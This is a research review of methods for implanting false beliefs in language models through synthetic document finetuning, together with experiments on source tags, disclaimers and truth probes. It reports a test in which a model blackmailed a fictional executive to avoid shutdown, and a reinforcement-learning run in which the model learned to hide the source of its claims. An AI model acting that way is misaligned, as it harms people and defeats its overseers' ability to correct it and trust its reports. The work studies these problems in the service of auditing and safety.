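Slocum and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning would weaken a model's agreement with implanted claims. They implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and tried four ways of lengthening its reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens. None consistently reduced agreement. In one case the model noted that 350°F was common advice and still settled on 450°F. It changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases, tending to move towards the truth on egregious claims and towards the falsehood on more plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues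 suspect that training for reasoning doesn't reward models for doubting what they already accept. The model also had no source to consult except the weights that SDF had changed, so it is unclear what it could have found by reasoning for longer.

### Plausibility and the amount of text

Claims began to take hold after training on somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. For plausible claims, repeating a small set of documents worked about as well as training once on a large set. Egregious claims needed more varied documents. For one of them, replacing 40,000 different documents with repetitions of 2,000 lowered agreement on open questions from 80% to 50%.

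The probability that the unmodified model assigned to a false claim was a good predictor of whether the claim could be implanted. Slocum and colleagues measured this probability with multiple-choice questions. An S-shaped curve based on it alone explained close to 60% of the variation in success among the 24 claims on most tests. The model's own plausibility ratings, from 1 to 10, predicted success much less well. Larger models were no harder to change. In three model families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, agreement with the implanted claims stayed level or rose with size.

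All of the synthetic documents in these experiments supported the false claim. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, mixed true and false texts to see how many falsehoods it takes to replace a fact. They continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on short texts about 52 questions with well-known answers. The false texts might call the object that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. They measured the model's preference as

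ΔLL = log p(correct answer) − log p(false answer)

If the model gives "puck" a probability of 60% and "ball" 20%, ΔLL is log 3, or about 1.1. A negative value means the model gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. The researchers also counted the answers the models wrote.

| Share of texts that were false | Share of answers that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
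| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, up to about 64% |

A model that had learned only from these texts would have no reason to prefer "puck" when half of them used "ball". But less than a third of the models' answers were false at that point, and about 25% to 35% matched neither version, so what the models had learned earlier probably still influenced their answers. The share of unclear answers stayed fairly constant as the falsehoods increased, so the models mostly moved from the right answer to the false one without a stage of visible uncertainty.

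Many of these changes were sudden. With only false texts, the preference shifted noticeably after about 1,000 of 12,000 training steps. At four texts per step, that is roughly 80 texts per question if they were evenly spread, far fewer than the thousands of documents that SDF needed. But these models were at most a tenth the size of Llama 3.3 70B, and one answer only had to become more likely than the other. Some of the suddenness may also come from the scoring, since a fact counts as replaced as soon as ΔLL falls below zero, even if the decline was gradual.

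### One model for any claim

SDF requires a new round of training for every claim or set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to treat any claim in a special "facts" tag as its own knowledge. They generated documents about thousands of false claims, put the relevant claim in the tag before each document, and computed the loss only on the document. To test the model, they filled the tag with a claim it had never seen and then used the model as an ordinary chatbot.

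The belief rate is the share of responses that act on the claim without mentioning the tag or the system prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate for Qwen3-8B was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Beyond the first 100 claims, each tenfold increase added about 0.1 on average. This trend can't continue for long because the rate can't exceed 1.

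The starting point is low partly because the original model usually named the source when it acted on a claim. On a separate set of 80 claims, it acted on the claim in the tag in 30% of responses, but did so without naming the source in only 8%. Naming the source is arguably the better behaviour, since the claim came from the prompt. Training taught the model to follow the claims more often and to stop naming their source.

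The results were weaker on claims from other sources. Sutradhar and Roger took 50 false claims that the original model rejected from two public datasets, such as that Mount Rushmore was made between 1927 and 1956 or that an actor was a haiku poet by profession. After training on 4,000 claims, the belief rate was about 0.6 on these and 0.76 on claims from their own generator. Larger models may also be more resistant. After training, Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of the claims, but most of the time it was following the tag, and it acted on the claim without citing the prompt in at most 20% of responses.

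The trained model also often gave up false claims when challenged. Sutradhar and Roger asked it whether it was sure, then told it that authoritative references stated the opposite. On 80 claims, it still asserted the false claim afterwards in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models given ordinary SDF on one claim each held to that claim more often. The single model also did worse on events after the cutoff. It had no earlier knowledge of these events, so it tended to attribute them to the prompt.

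### Rewarding the measure

Sutradhar and Roger then tried to stop the model from citing the tag by using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. The reward was 1 if the model acted on the claim and never named the tag or system prompt as a source, even in its reasoning, and 0 otherwise. The belief rate rose, and on some tests it almost matched that of ordinary SDF. The share of conversations in which the model still held on to the claim after two rounds of push-back rose from 47% to 55%.

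The reward was almost identical to the belief rate, which makes a rise in that rate hard to interpret. Suppose that, out of 100 answers, 50 state the claim as known, 30 follow it but mention the tag, and 20 reject it. The belief rate is 50%. Reinforcement learning can raise it to 80% either by making the model take the claim as fact in the 30 cases or by only making it stop mentioning the tag. Before this training, a mention of the tag was a clue to where the answer had come from, but afterwards we can infer very little from its absence, because the reward penalized mentions whatever their cause.

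Some of Sutradhar and Roger's unsuccessful attempts show how easily this happens. With one early reward, the model acted on 95% of the claims, but in most of those answers it exploited a loophole by citing the prompt indirectly. In another run, the belief rate reached 100% because the model had almost stopped writing out its reasoning, where a citation would have appeared. For their main results, they tested the model on new kinds of question. This would catch a habit tied to the training questions, but not a general habit of leaving out citations. They therefore also read the model's activations, which the reward had not targeted.

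Ordinary SDF avoids the worst of this problem because it trains on documents and tests on conversations. Training on the documents never rewards the model for resisting a debate opponent. If developers trained models on debates or Fermi estimates to deepen a belief, those tests would lose much of their value as evidence.

### Taking a claim back

A developer can easily undo SDF when it was done with LoRA, as it was in Slocum and colleagues' work. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone, so removing the added weights restores the original model. It is harder to tell whether anything the model reads or learns later can change its answer back.

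Evidence in the prompt can reduce a model's agreement with implanted claims. Slocum and colleagues gave models trained with synthetic document finetuning (SDF) a simulated web search that returned a full account of the real facts, and agreement with the implanted claims fell substantially. This was much more effective than debate or instructions to think critically. Helton holds that a belief must be open to evidence, so this result seems to favour calling these states beliefs. However, for most kinds of claim, a search result that supported the false claim changed the unmodified model's answers by about as much, even though that model had learned the truth in pretraining. The models' response to search results therefore reveals little about implanted claims in particular. The correction also lasts only for that conversation.

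Churina and colleagues tried to restore the right answer by activation patching. They ran the original and altered models on the same question, copied the original's activations at one layer into the altered model, and let it finish. This changed the preference back to the correct answer in up to 56.8% of cases. Patching worked best in the later layers and became less effective as the preference for the false answer grew stronger (the correlation was −0.74 in the 3-billion-parameter model).

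The patch suggests that the remaining layers could still turn the correct information into a correct answer. It doesn't show that the altered weights still held the old fact, because the patch brought that information in from another model.

A more direct test would be to retrain the cake model on documents that presuppose 350°F and count how many it takes to reverse the effect of SDF's 40,000. If a few hundred were enough, the original knowledge had probably survived SDF. If it took as many as teaching a similar model a new temperature from scratch, SDF had probably overwritten that knowledge.

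### Side effects

A model trained on documents about one subject tends to bring it up too often. Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and then asked the model how US regulators usually evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases. The model used Relyvrio as its example and cited a made-up result from the false documents. The tag and the web pages greatly reduced such mentions, but they remained more frequent than in the unmodified model. These mentions can help an auditor discover what someone has implanted.

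Training on invented things can also weaken a model's ability to recognize that something is invented. Sutradhar and Roger measured this with a test from Nutter and colleagues. They asked whether an entity was real or fictional and compared the probabilities of the next word:

p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

They then subtracted the average p for 24 fictional entities from the average for 24 real ones of the same kinds. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. One set of fictional entities contained famous ones, such as Hogwarts, and the other contained names the models had never seen, such as the mineral orrenite or the Ondari River.

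| Model | Separation, famous fiction | Separation, new inventions | Average p for new inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.992 | 0.938 | 0.008 |
| SDF on a single claim | 0.925 | 0.620 | 0.343 |
| One model for any claim | 0.985 | 0.842 | 0.116 |

The models still treated real things as real, with p at about 0.95 or higher, but they became more likely to treat unfamiliar names as real too. This is a reasonable generalization from thousands of confident documents about people, places and effects that were new to the model. The figures for SDF are averages over 25 models, each trained on a different claim. The model trained on many claims avoided much of the damage, perhaps because its training included ordinary questions with no claim in the tag.

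Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the change. Churina and colleagues found more obvious damage. Their altered models did much worse on a common-sense test, though scores for truthfulness and for helpful, harmless behaviour mostly held steady. Scores on the common-sense test fell far less in models trained for as long on true texts. When asked to justify a false answer early in training, an altered model gave fluent explanations, for example that helium has four protons. After more than 1,000 steps it still gave the false answer, but its explanations broke down into repetition. Churina and colleagues did not mix in ordinary web pages, so their method may be harsher than SDF as Slocum and colleagues practise it.

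Training on false claims may also change behaviour unrelated to those claims. Sutradhar and Roger placed Qwen3.6-27B in a fictional company where it learned that an executive who was having an affair was about to shut it down. With no claim in the facts tag, the original model blackmailed him in 121 of 240 runs, and the model trained to follow the tag did so in 33 of 240, although it had not been trained to blackmail less. Claims in the tag don't necessarily control behaviour, however. Adding a claim that the situation was real and not a test made no clear difference to how often the model blackmailed the executive.

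### New contents, same trust

SDF changes one of the claims a model relies on, and it works because of default trust. The cake documents give no proof that 450°F is right, and the model learns the new temperature the same way it learned the old one.

If synthetic document finetuning (SDF) also weakened a model's trust in its training data, a model that knew about SDF should be harder to change. Slocum and colleagues tested this by training a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post describing the technique, then implanting false claims as usual. The claims took hold just as well. A person who learned that their teachers sometimes planted false textbooks would probably read the next one more carefully. The model could have learned the equivalent fact about its developers, but nothing in the training procedure requires it to use that fact before its weights are adjusted.

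The results on invented entities complicate this a little. A model that has become more willing to accept orrenite as a real mineral has become more trusting in a way that goes beyond one false claim. Training with the facts tag goes further, because it teaches the model to treat anything in one part of the prompt as if it had learned it in pretraining. This extends the model's trust to a new source without making it more critical of its training text.

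If a developer had revised the model's default trust in its training data, the same 40,000 cake documents should change the model's beliefs less when they come from a source with a record of errors than when they come from a reliable one.

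## Whether models give less weight to unreliable training text

Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a small version of that test. They gave a model text from two sources, one consistently right and one consistently wrong, and found that it then learned more from new text by the reliable source. Nobody had designed the training to produce this effect. They call it implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned.

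### A source with a record

The sources were random six-character strings, or tags, placed at the start of short definitions. The researchers gave each of 4,000 famous people a meaningless alias. A definition such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" means that, according to the source "qwerty", xyz is Cleopatra. Because the tags were random, nothing in the pretraining data of the model (Pythia, with 2.8 billion parameters) could make one tag look more trustworthy than another.

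In the first stage, the model trained on definitions and, in separate documents, on questions and answers that used aliases instead of names. For about 1,000 people, the definition had the reliable tag and agreed with the answers. If xyz was defined as Cleopatra, for example, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". For another 1,000, the definition had the unreliable tag and named someone the answers didn't fit. For example, an alias might be defined as Socrates even though, according to the answers, that person lived in the UK.

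In the second stage, the model trained only on new definitions, covering about 320 people for each tag. This stage included no questions, so nothing rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, and it learned to predict both sets of definitions equally well. The researchers then asked about the new aliases and scored the answers as though every new definition were true. Over 20 runs, each with new aliases and tags, the model scored higher on people introduced by the reliable tag. The difference was small for questions about their lives and larger when the researchers asked for the name behind an alias.

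The effect grew with the tags' reliability. When each tag was right half the time in the first stage, the model treated them the same. When the good tag was right 95% of the time and the bad one wrong 95% of the time, the model absorbed the good tag's false definitions more than the bad tag's true ones, even though it had also trained on answers that contradicted the false ones. "Reliable" here means only that a source agrees with the rest of the training text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could come to trust conspiracy theories in the same way if enough other text seemed to support them.

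As a baseline, the second stage also included definitions with a tag the model had never seen. When asked for names, the model did better on these than on definitions with the reliable tag. The researchers cannot explain this, and the model did better with the reliable tag when they merged the two stages into one. Still, the result makes the experiment better evidence that a bad record lowers a model's trust in a source than that a good record raises it.

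The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at one billion parameters. This may be partly because the task requires knowing, for example, that Socrates did not live in the UK. In a version about numbers, which needs no such knowledge, a tiny model trained from scratch showed a weak but statistically clear effect. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, showed it too. All these models are small by current standards, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only artificial data.

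### How a tag could affect learning

At the logits, two equally surprising sentences push a model equally hard, but they can change its weights differently. One proposed explanation, gradient alignment, starts from that difference. Let g_d be the gradient from a definition and g_q the gradient from a question about the same alias. If the model takes a small training step of size η on the definition, its loss on the question changes by approximately

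−η (g_d · g_q)

Suppose η is 0.1 and g_d is (1, 0). If g_q is (0.8, 0.6), the loss on the question falls by 0.08. If g_q is (0, 1), training on the definition doesn't help with the question, however well the model learns the definition.

Training on small batches of examples tends to favour weights at which the gradients from different examples agree. In the first stage, agreement between the gradient of a definition and that of the answers to questions about it helps the model if the definition has the reliable tag, but does harm if it has the unreliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the angle between these two gradients after the first stage, before the model had seen any of the new definitions, and found closer alignment for new definitions with the reliable tag. Larger batches weakened the effect, and it essentially disappeared when the batch was nearly the whole dataset,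 though the model also lost much of its accuracy. The alignment result nearly restates the finding, since a definition that improves the answers must have a gradient that points roughly the same way as theirs. It remains unclear how the tag came to control this alignment.

The other explanation is selective retrieval. The model might store definitions from the two tags in different places and learn to retrieve mainly from the place that had given right answers. To test this, the researchers trained a probe to predict which tag had introduced an alias, using the model's activations while it answered a question about that alias. With the usual word order, the probe did no better than guessing. It succeeded when the alias came before the tag in the definition. So the model probably doesn't recall that a fact came from a bad source and then discount it. It might still retrieve only from where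 the good tag's definitions are stored, without keeping a record of the tag that a probe could detect.

### Source labels on real web pages

Developers can add similar tags in pretraining, since they usually know where a web page came from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each page for the first 90% of training. They left the name out of the loss, and they used plain pages for the last 10% so that the model would also work without labels. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens had about the same average score on ten standard tests as one trained normally on 240 billion.

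It is tempting to conclude that the model had learned which sites to trust. But other labels worked about as well.

| Label before each page | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Domain name | 56.7 |
| Domain name replaced by a random string | 56.7 |
| Only the ending, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| Short topic written by another model | 56.6 |

The random strings don't rule out the explanation that models learn to trust particular sites, because a model can learn how reliable the text labeled with a random string is, as Pythia did. The topics fit that explanation less well, because a topic such as "technology leader biography" doesn't identify a source, yet it helped almost as much as the domain name. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritize useful groups of documents, or that the labels may only help it organize the text, without it learning anything about quality.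 They ran each experiment only once and did not test either hypothesis.

Their model did distinguish good sites from bad ones. When they put the address of a trivia site before common-sense questions, it got 60.9% right, compared with 53.6% after the address of 4chan. But the model may only have been imitating each site, which doesn't require learning more from one than from the other.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, come closer to measuring how a label affects learning. They trained small models on invented biographies and calculated that, after 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter. Each biography contains about 47.6 bits of information apart from the name, so a model with a million parameters could hold some 42,000 biographies.

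They then diluted the useful biographies until seven-eighths of the training tokens came from biographies of 100 million other people. The models stored far less about the useful set unless training went on much longer. Putting one special token before each useful biography, much as a domain name might appear before a web page, recovered some of the lost knowledge. The "junk" biographies were as accurate as the useful ones, but their facts appeared too rarely to be worth learning, so the token marked which facts would recur rather than which were accurate.

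Labels may also have a drawback. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that, on text from artificial grammars, models trained with labels were worse than models trained without them at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short prompt, but about as good with a longer one. A model that is always given the source in a label may get less practice at recognizing unreliable text by reading it.

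### Plain warnings

A random tag doesn't indicate whether text is reliable until a model has seen in training how reliable text with that tag is. In the documents they used for synthetic document finetuning (SDF), Slocum and colleagues tried cues that any human reader would understand without such training.

They first had Claude rewrite the documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to believable invented ones, or to sources with no affiliations. The resulting models accepted the false claims equally often. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered acceptance somewhat on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. Schuster and colleagues found that models can use source cues in a prompt, preferring information from government agencies to information from social media users, but no sources disagreed with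 each other in the SDF documents.

Next they put a disclaimer at the top of every document, stating that the document was synthetic and that someone had inserted it to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarized the false story and pointed out which parts were untrue. A third version called the document a fake from "Makebelievistan". All three weakened belief in the egregious claims, such as the inverse cube law of gravity, but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. They found the same pattern when they moved the disclaimer into synthetic conversations between a user and an assistant.

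The models understood the disclaimers. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, they identified the disclaimer and recognized that the contents were false. Even without a disclaimer, the original Llama model rated the documents on most of the claims as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as those with one. After training, the altered models rated documents about their own implanted claims as more realistic, and for some plausible claims as more realistic than ordinary web pages. Training a model beforehand on a description of SDF made no difference, and neither did putting that description in the system prompt of a model that already held a false belief.

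This is less surprising given that models are trained to predict the next token. In a document that begins with a warning and then describes baking a cake at 450°F, the next token after "bake at" is still 450. The warning doesn't make that figure less likely to appear, so training still pushes the model to predict it. To avoid absorbing the claim, the model would have to learn that documents with this warning give 450°F without also learning that 450°F is the right temperature. Both lessons predict the training documents equally well.

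Krasheninnikov and colleagues saw something similar with a much simpler warning. In a side experiment, they skipped the first stage and replaced the random tags with the words "is" and "is not". The model did better on the "is" pairs when asked for names, but not when asked questions such as where the person had lived. Even a plain "not" apparently had little influence on what the model concluded from a definition.

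### Pretending

One intervention did block the false beliefs. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that included a system prompt. The prompt contained the false description, labelled it as false, and instructed the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the prompt and asked their usual questions, the model no longer accepted the claims. They suggest that the training changed a role-playing part of the model but not its ordinary, truthful character.

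A simpler explanation is that the prompt already contained the answers. If reading the false description raises the model's probability for "450" from 5% to 98%, the gradient at that token's logit shrinks from −0.95 to −0.02, leaving little to learn. If this explanation is right, the model would have learned just as little if the system prompt had presented the same description as true.

The experiments with documents are some evidence against this. The long disclaimer also summarized the false story, but it hardly affected belief in the plausible claims. A similar summary with an instruction to pretend had more effect. It prevented belief in the egregious claims, and for claims in general it substantially lowered scores on a test in which the model sees the true and false descriptions and chooses the more likely one. So the instruction to pretend seems to matter, although only the conversations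 blocked belief completely. The experiments lack a comparison with conversations that have the full description in the system prompt but no instruction to pretend.

### Why the results differ

The small models gave less weight to text marked with a random string that had previously appeared with unreliable text, while the large model gave no less weight to text plainly labeled as false. The experiments differed in several ways that could explain these results.

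| | Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Slocum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | Random tag | Disclaimer, or the standing of people and institutions |
| Evidence of what the cue was worth | Answers that agreed or disagreed with about 1,000 definitions per tag | None in the finetuning data |
| What the model already knew | Nothing about the aliases | Often something that contradicted the claim |
| Text for each new claim | One short definition, repeated ten times | 40,000 documents |
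| Effect of the cue | Small but consistent | Only on egregious claims |

The second row is probably the most important. Pythia had trained on text where ignoring the difference between the tags made its predictions worse, but nothing in the SDF documents penalized a model for treating a text with a disclaimer as true. The model could interpret the disclaimers, but that may not be enough to change how it learns.

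The amount of text could also have hidden a real effect. If a disclaimer made the model learn only a quarter as much from each document, 40,000 documents with disclaimers would teach it as much as 10,000 without them. Slocum and colleagues found that the plausible claims already did well on direct questions with 10,000 documents, so a discount of three-quarters would be easy to miss. It would show up mainly in the egregious claims, which kept benefiting from more documents, and the disclaimers did weaken those claims. But egregious claims also conflict with the most prior knowledge, and a warning may simply make that knowledge easier to use.

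These explanations predict different results when the model trains on only 2,000 or 5,000 documents. If the amount of text is responsible, disclaimers should then weaken plausible claims too. If the missing record is responsible, disclaimers should still have no effect until the model has trained on text in which documents with disclaimers repeatedly turn out to be wrong about matters that other text settles. Researchers could test this by giving a model that training and then implanting the cake temperature with and without a disclaimer. Until someone runs both experiments on the same model, we can't fully reconcile the two bodies of work. Together they make it likely that training can teach a model to discount a source, but they give little reason to think that a model will discount a source just because it can recognize that the source is unreliable.

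### What people do with warnings

A model that learns a claim from a document marked "false" may still believe the claim. Its failure to heed the warning doesn't rule out belief, since people often fail to heed such warnings too.

In a 1993 study called *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read*, the psychologists Daniel Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Patrick Malone showed people crime reports and told them that any statements in red were false. Among readers who had to do a distracting task at the same time, those whose reports contained false statements that made the crime sound worse recommended prison terms nearly twice as long as those whose false statements made it sound milder. Undistracted readers were much less affected. Following Spinoza, Gilbert argued that people at first accept any statement they understand, and that rejecting it is a further step that requires attention. Later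 experiments by Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov (2005) suggest that this claim is too strong, since people can withhold belief when they learn something useful from a statement being false.

Corrections often fail even when people remember them. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994) had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one stated that the closet had been empty. Many readers still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire, though they did so less if the messages supplied another cause. Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and David Tang (2010) warned people in advance that information might be misleading, which is close to putting a disclaimer at the top of a document. Specific warnings reduced the influence of the retracted information but did not eliminate it.

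The results on plausibility also have a parallel in people. Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand (2018) found that a single earlier exposure to a fake headline made people rate it as more accurate, even when it was labeled as disputed by fact-checkers. Repetition didn't make people rate extremely implausible statements as more accurate.

If ignoring a warning showed that a state isn't a belief, many of the opinions people formed in these experiments wouldn't be beliefs either. Helton's condition avoids this result because it concerns only later revision. Inferring that a model's state isn't a belief would require the stronger premise that no information about a source could ever change what the model learns from it. The experiment with random tags counts against that premise, at least for small models.

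Undistracted readers mostly disregarded the red statements, and specific warnings helped with the retracted ones. But the disclaimers barely affected a model's belief in plausible claims, even though it was trained on tens of thousands of them. This may be because training resembles distracted reading, in that the weights change without the model first thinking about the document. Researchers could let it do so by having it comment on each document's reliability, then training it on the document and the comment together. The comments would have to leave out the true figure, since otherwise the model could just learn 350°F from them.

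### A model that knows about planted documents

Anthropic has published a description of SDF, and other researchers have written about it, so future models will probably read about it in pretraining. That gives them some reason to be suspicious, but not of everything. If 95% of the claims a model has learned are true, and developers then plant one false claim for every thousand it has learned, the share of true claims falls only to 94.9%. A model that responded by doubting all its training text would be making a much bigger mistake than one that trusted it as much as before.

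A model could have good reason to doubt a particular claim. Suppose thousands of documents in a similar style all give the same surprising figure, and this pattern is 2,000 times as common among planted claims as among others. If one claim in a thousand is planted, the odds that this one was planted are about 2 to 1. Text that merely looks synthetic would justify much less suspicion, because synthetic text can be true. Slocum and colleagues implanted true facts by the same method in one of their experiments, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that rewriting training text with a language model does little to reduce how much knowledge a model can store.

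Applying such reasoning is harder for a model. To treat the cake temperature as unreliable after training, it would need some record of where the figure came from, and in the experiment with random tags the probe usually found none. To do so during training, it would need to have already learned to give unreliable text less weight. Slocum and colleagues expect that greater awareness could in principle make their method less effective on future models, but they found little sign of this in the models they tested.

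Developers plant false claims in training data for safety research, for instance to build models with known flaws on which to practise audits. A model that learned to discount planted documents would undermine some of that work, and it might also discount true things that developers later want it to accept. This would matter a lot if developers one day wanted to offer a deal to a model whose goals differ from theirs, a case Lukas Finnveden considers in *Being honest with AIs* (2025). The model would have little reason to accept if developers routinely lied to models. Anthropic writes in its 2026 constitution for Claude that it cares about being honest with the model but has to weigh this against other needs, such as testing the model in artificial scenarios.

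Finnveden proposes that developers reserve a special marker for statements they promise are true, and keep it out of any text in which they deceive a model. They could then still use planted documents and fictional tests. A model could learn of the promise by reading about it, but the results with disclaimers suggest that understanding a label may do little to change how a model learns from the text after it. The marker would probably also need a record of accuracy, like the reliable tag. If it worked as that tag did when it was right 95% of the time, its false statements would be more convincing than true statements from a source with a bad record, so even rare misuse could do harm. Developers would also have to check that a model learned more from text with the marker than from text with an unfamiliar one, since the reliable tag did not always pass this check.

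## Looking for trust in a model's internal activations

After a model is trained on planted documents, its answers show what it learned but not whether it recorded where a claim came from. Researchers can look for such a record in the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes at each layer as it processes text. They usually use a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. Most of this work concerns truth rather than trust. A truth probe separates statements that the model represents as true from those it represents as false, and a trust probe would use the same method with different labels.

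### How a truth probe works

Researchers start with statements whose truth they know, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy". They run each one through the model and save the activation at one layer, often at the last token, when the network has processed the whole statement. If a is that list of numbers, a linear probe computes

p(true) = σ(w · a + b)

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability.

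Logistic regression can choose w and b by minimizing the cross-entropy loss on the labelled statements. A mass-mean probe is simpler: it subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones and uses the difference as w. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the averages are (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. Then w is (2, 0), and setting b to −4 puts the boundary halfway between the averages. A new statement with the activation (2.5, 7) gets σ(5 − 4), or 73%.

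A useful probe has to work on subjects it wasn't trained on. The post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes training a mass-mean probe for Llama-3 8B only on statements about what Spanish words mean. The probe averaged 93.5% accuracy on statements about where cities are and which of two numbers is smaller.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reviews some of the early work. Burns and colleagues (2023) separated true from false statements without labels, and Azaria and Mitchell (2023) did so by training a nonlinear classifier on labelled statements. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that a linear probe could also separate them, and that moving activations along the probe's direction changed how the model judged a statement. But Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on negated versions of the same statements.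 They objected that a probe may detect something that only correlates with truth. For example, true statements about cities probably also resemble the training text more closely than false ones do. A probe that detected this resemblance would score as well on those statements as one that detected truth, but would also classify a myth as true if enough documents repeated it.

Bürger's model of activations, which *Social Priors* (2026) uses for its own probe, shows how negation can mislead a classifier:

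a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average activation for a set of statements, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction t_G marks truth in general, while t_P marks truth with a sign that flips for negated statements. As an example, with μ = (0, 0), t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2), we can build two mass-mean probes with b = 0, each of which classifies a statement as true when its score is positive.

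| Statement | Activation | Score, probe trained on affirmative statements | Score, probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| False, affirmative | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| True, negated | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| False, negated | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The probe trained only on affirmative statements gets every negated one wrong, although it looked perfect on its training set. Training on both kinds removes the problem. *Social Priors* reports that a probe for the general direction in Qwen3-32B has an AUROC of 1.0 on affirmative statements and 1.0 on negated ones.

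Truth probes still fail under some other changes of setting. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested linear probes on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The probes generalized well across all five and to most tests of honesty, but they did little better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. The paper proposes that some truth directions in a model cover many subjects and others only a few. If a model gave up Madrid as Spain's capital after an appeal to friendship, a truth probe would therefore be a poor way to find out whether its belief had changed or it was only being agreeable.

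### Probing implanted claims

Slocum and colleagues used truth probes to examine the false claims they had implanted. They trained a probe on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, using activations from the altered Llama 70B model. For each question about an implanted claim, they gave the probe one statement with the false answer and one with the real answer. The claim passed only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the real one as false. Random classification would pass a claim a quarter of the time.

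Claims implanted by synthetic document finetuning (SDF) mostly passed, except for the most egregious ones. So did claims that appeared only in a model's system prompt, even though prompted models often abandoned their claims when challenged. A pass therefore suggests that the model is treating the claim as true at that moment, but is little evidence that it will continue to do so.

An adversarial probe is a stricter test than a standard probe, which is trained only on ordinary facts. The adversarial probe is also trained on labelled examples of implanted claims, so its training searches for any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from true statements. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the one left out.

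These probes picked out most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed all the SDF claims about events after the training cutoff, and three of the five about events before it. The search found no linear boundary between the missed claims and genuine knowledge, though a more complex classifier might find a difference.

The model did not necessarily disbelieve the claims that the probes caught. Something about the documents, such as their vocabulary, could leave a trace in the activations without making the model doubt the claims, just as a person can remember which of their beliefs came from a particular teacher and hold all of them equally firmly. Slocum and colleagues included true implanted facts to guard against this, since a probe that merely detected synthetic origin would have misclassified them. When they left these facts out, the probes caught more of the claims about events before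 the cutoff, so the activations probably did contain some trace of how the model had learned the claims.

Slocum and colleagues also examined what one adversarial probe relied on, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, many of which a person can interpret. The probe used features for truth and falsity, but also features for hypothetical scenarios, which counted against a claim, and for "normalness", which counted in its favour. The hypothetical features are some evidence that the model did not fully accept these claims. The normalness features are weaker evidence, because the synthetic documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have relied on that difference.

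### When the model learned something

Activations do retain one kind of information about the origins of training data, namely when the model was trained on it. *Fresh in Memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) finetuned Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets in sequence. Each contained questions and answers about different famous people, with aliases in place of their names. The datasets were otherwise alike, so only the order of training distinguished them. The researchers then asked the model who each alias stood for, using a question it had not seen in training, and recorded its activations before it answered.

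The average activations for the six datasets, projected onto a plane, lay almost on a straight line in the order of training. A linear probe could distinguish people in the first dataset from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people not used to train the probe. Neighbouring datasets were harder to distinguish. Differences in the size of the activations or in the model's confidence could not fully explain the result.

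The direction mostly reflects how recently the model trained on something. Training the model again on one of the earlier datasets moved that dataset's average to the most recent end of the line. More training on a dataset also pushed its average that way. But recency can't be the whole explanation, because after 30 more passes through all six datasets mixed together, a probe could still separate the first dataset from the last with about 63% accuracy, although the model had now seen both equally recently.

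To test whether the model itself could use this information, Krasheninnikov and colleagues took a version trained on two datasets in sequence and finetuned it to name the stage at which it had learned an alias. It was right 79.8% of the time on aliases left out of that finetuning, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers don't claim that models ordinarily use this information.

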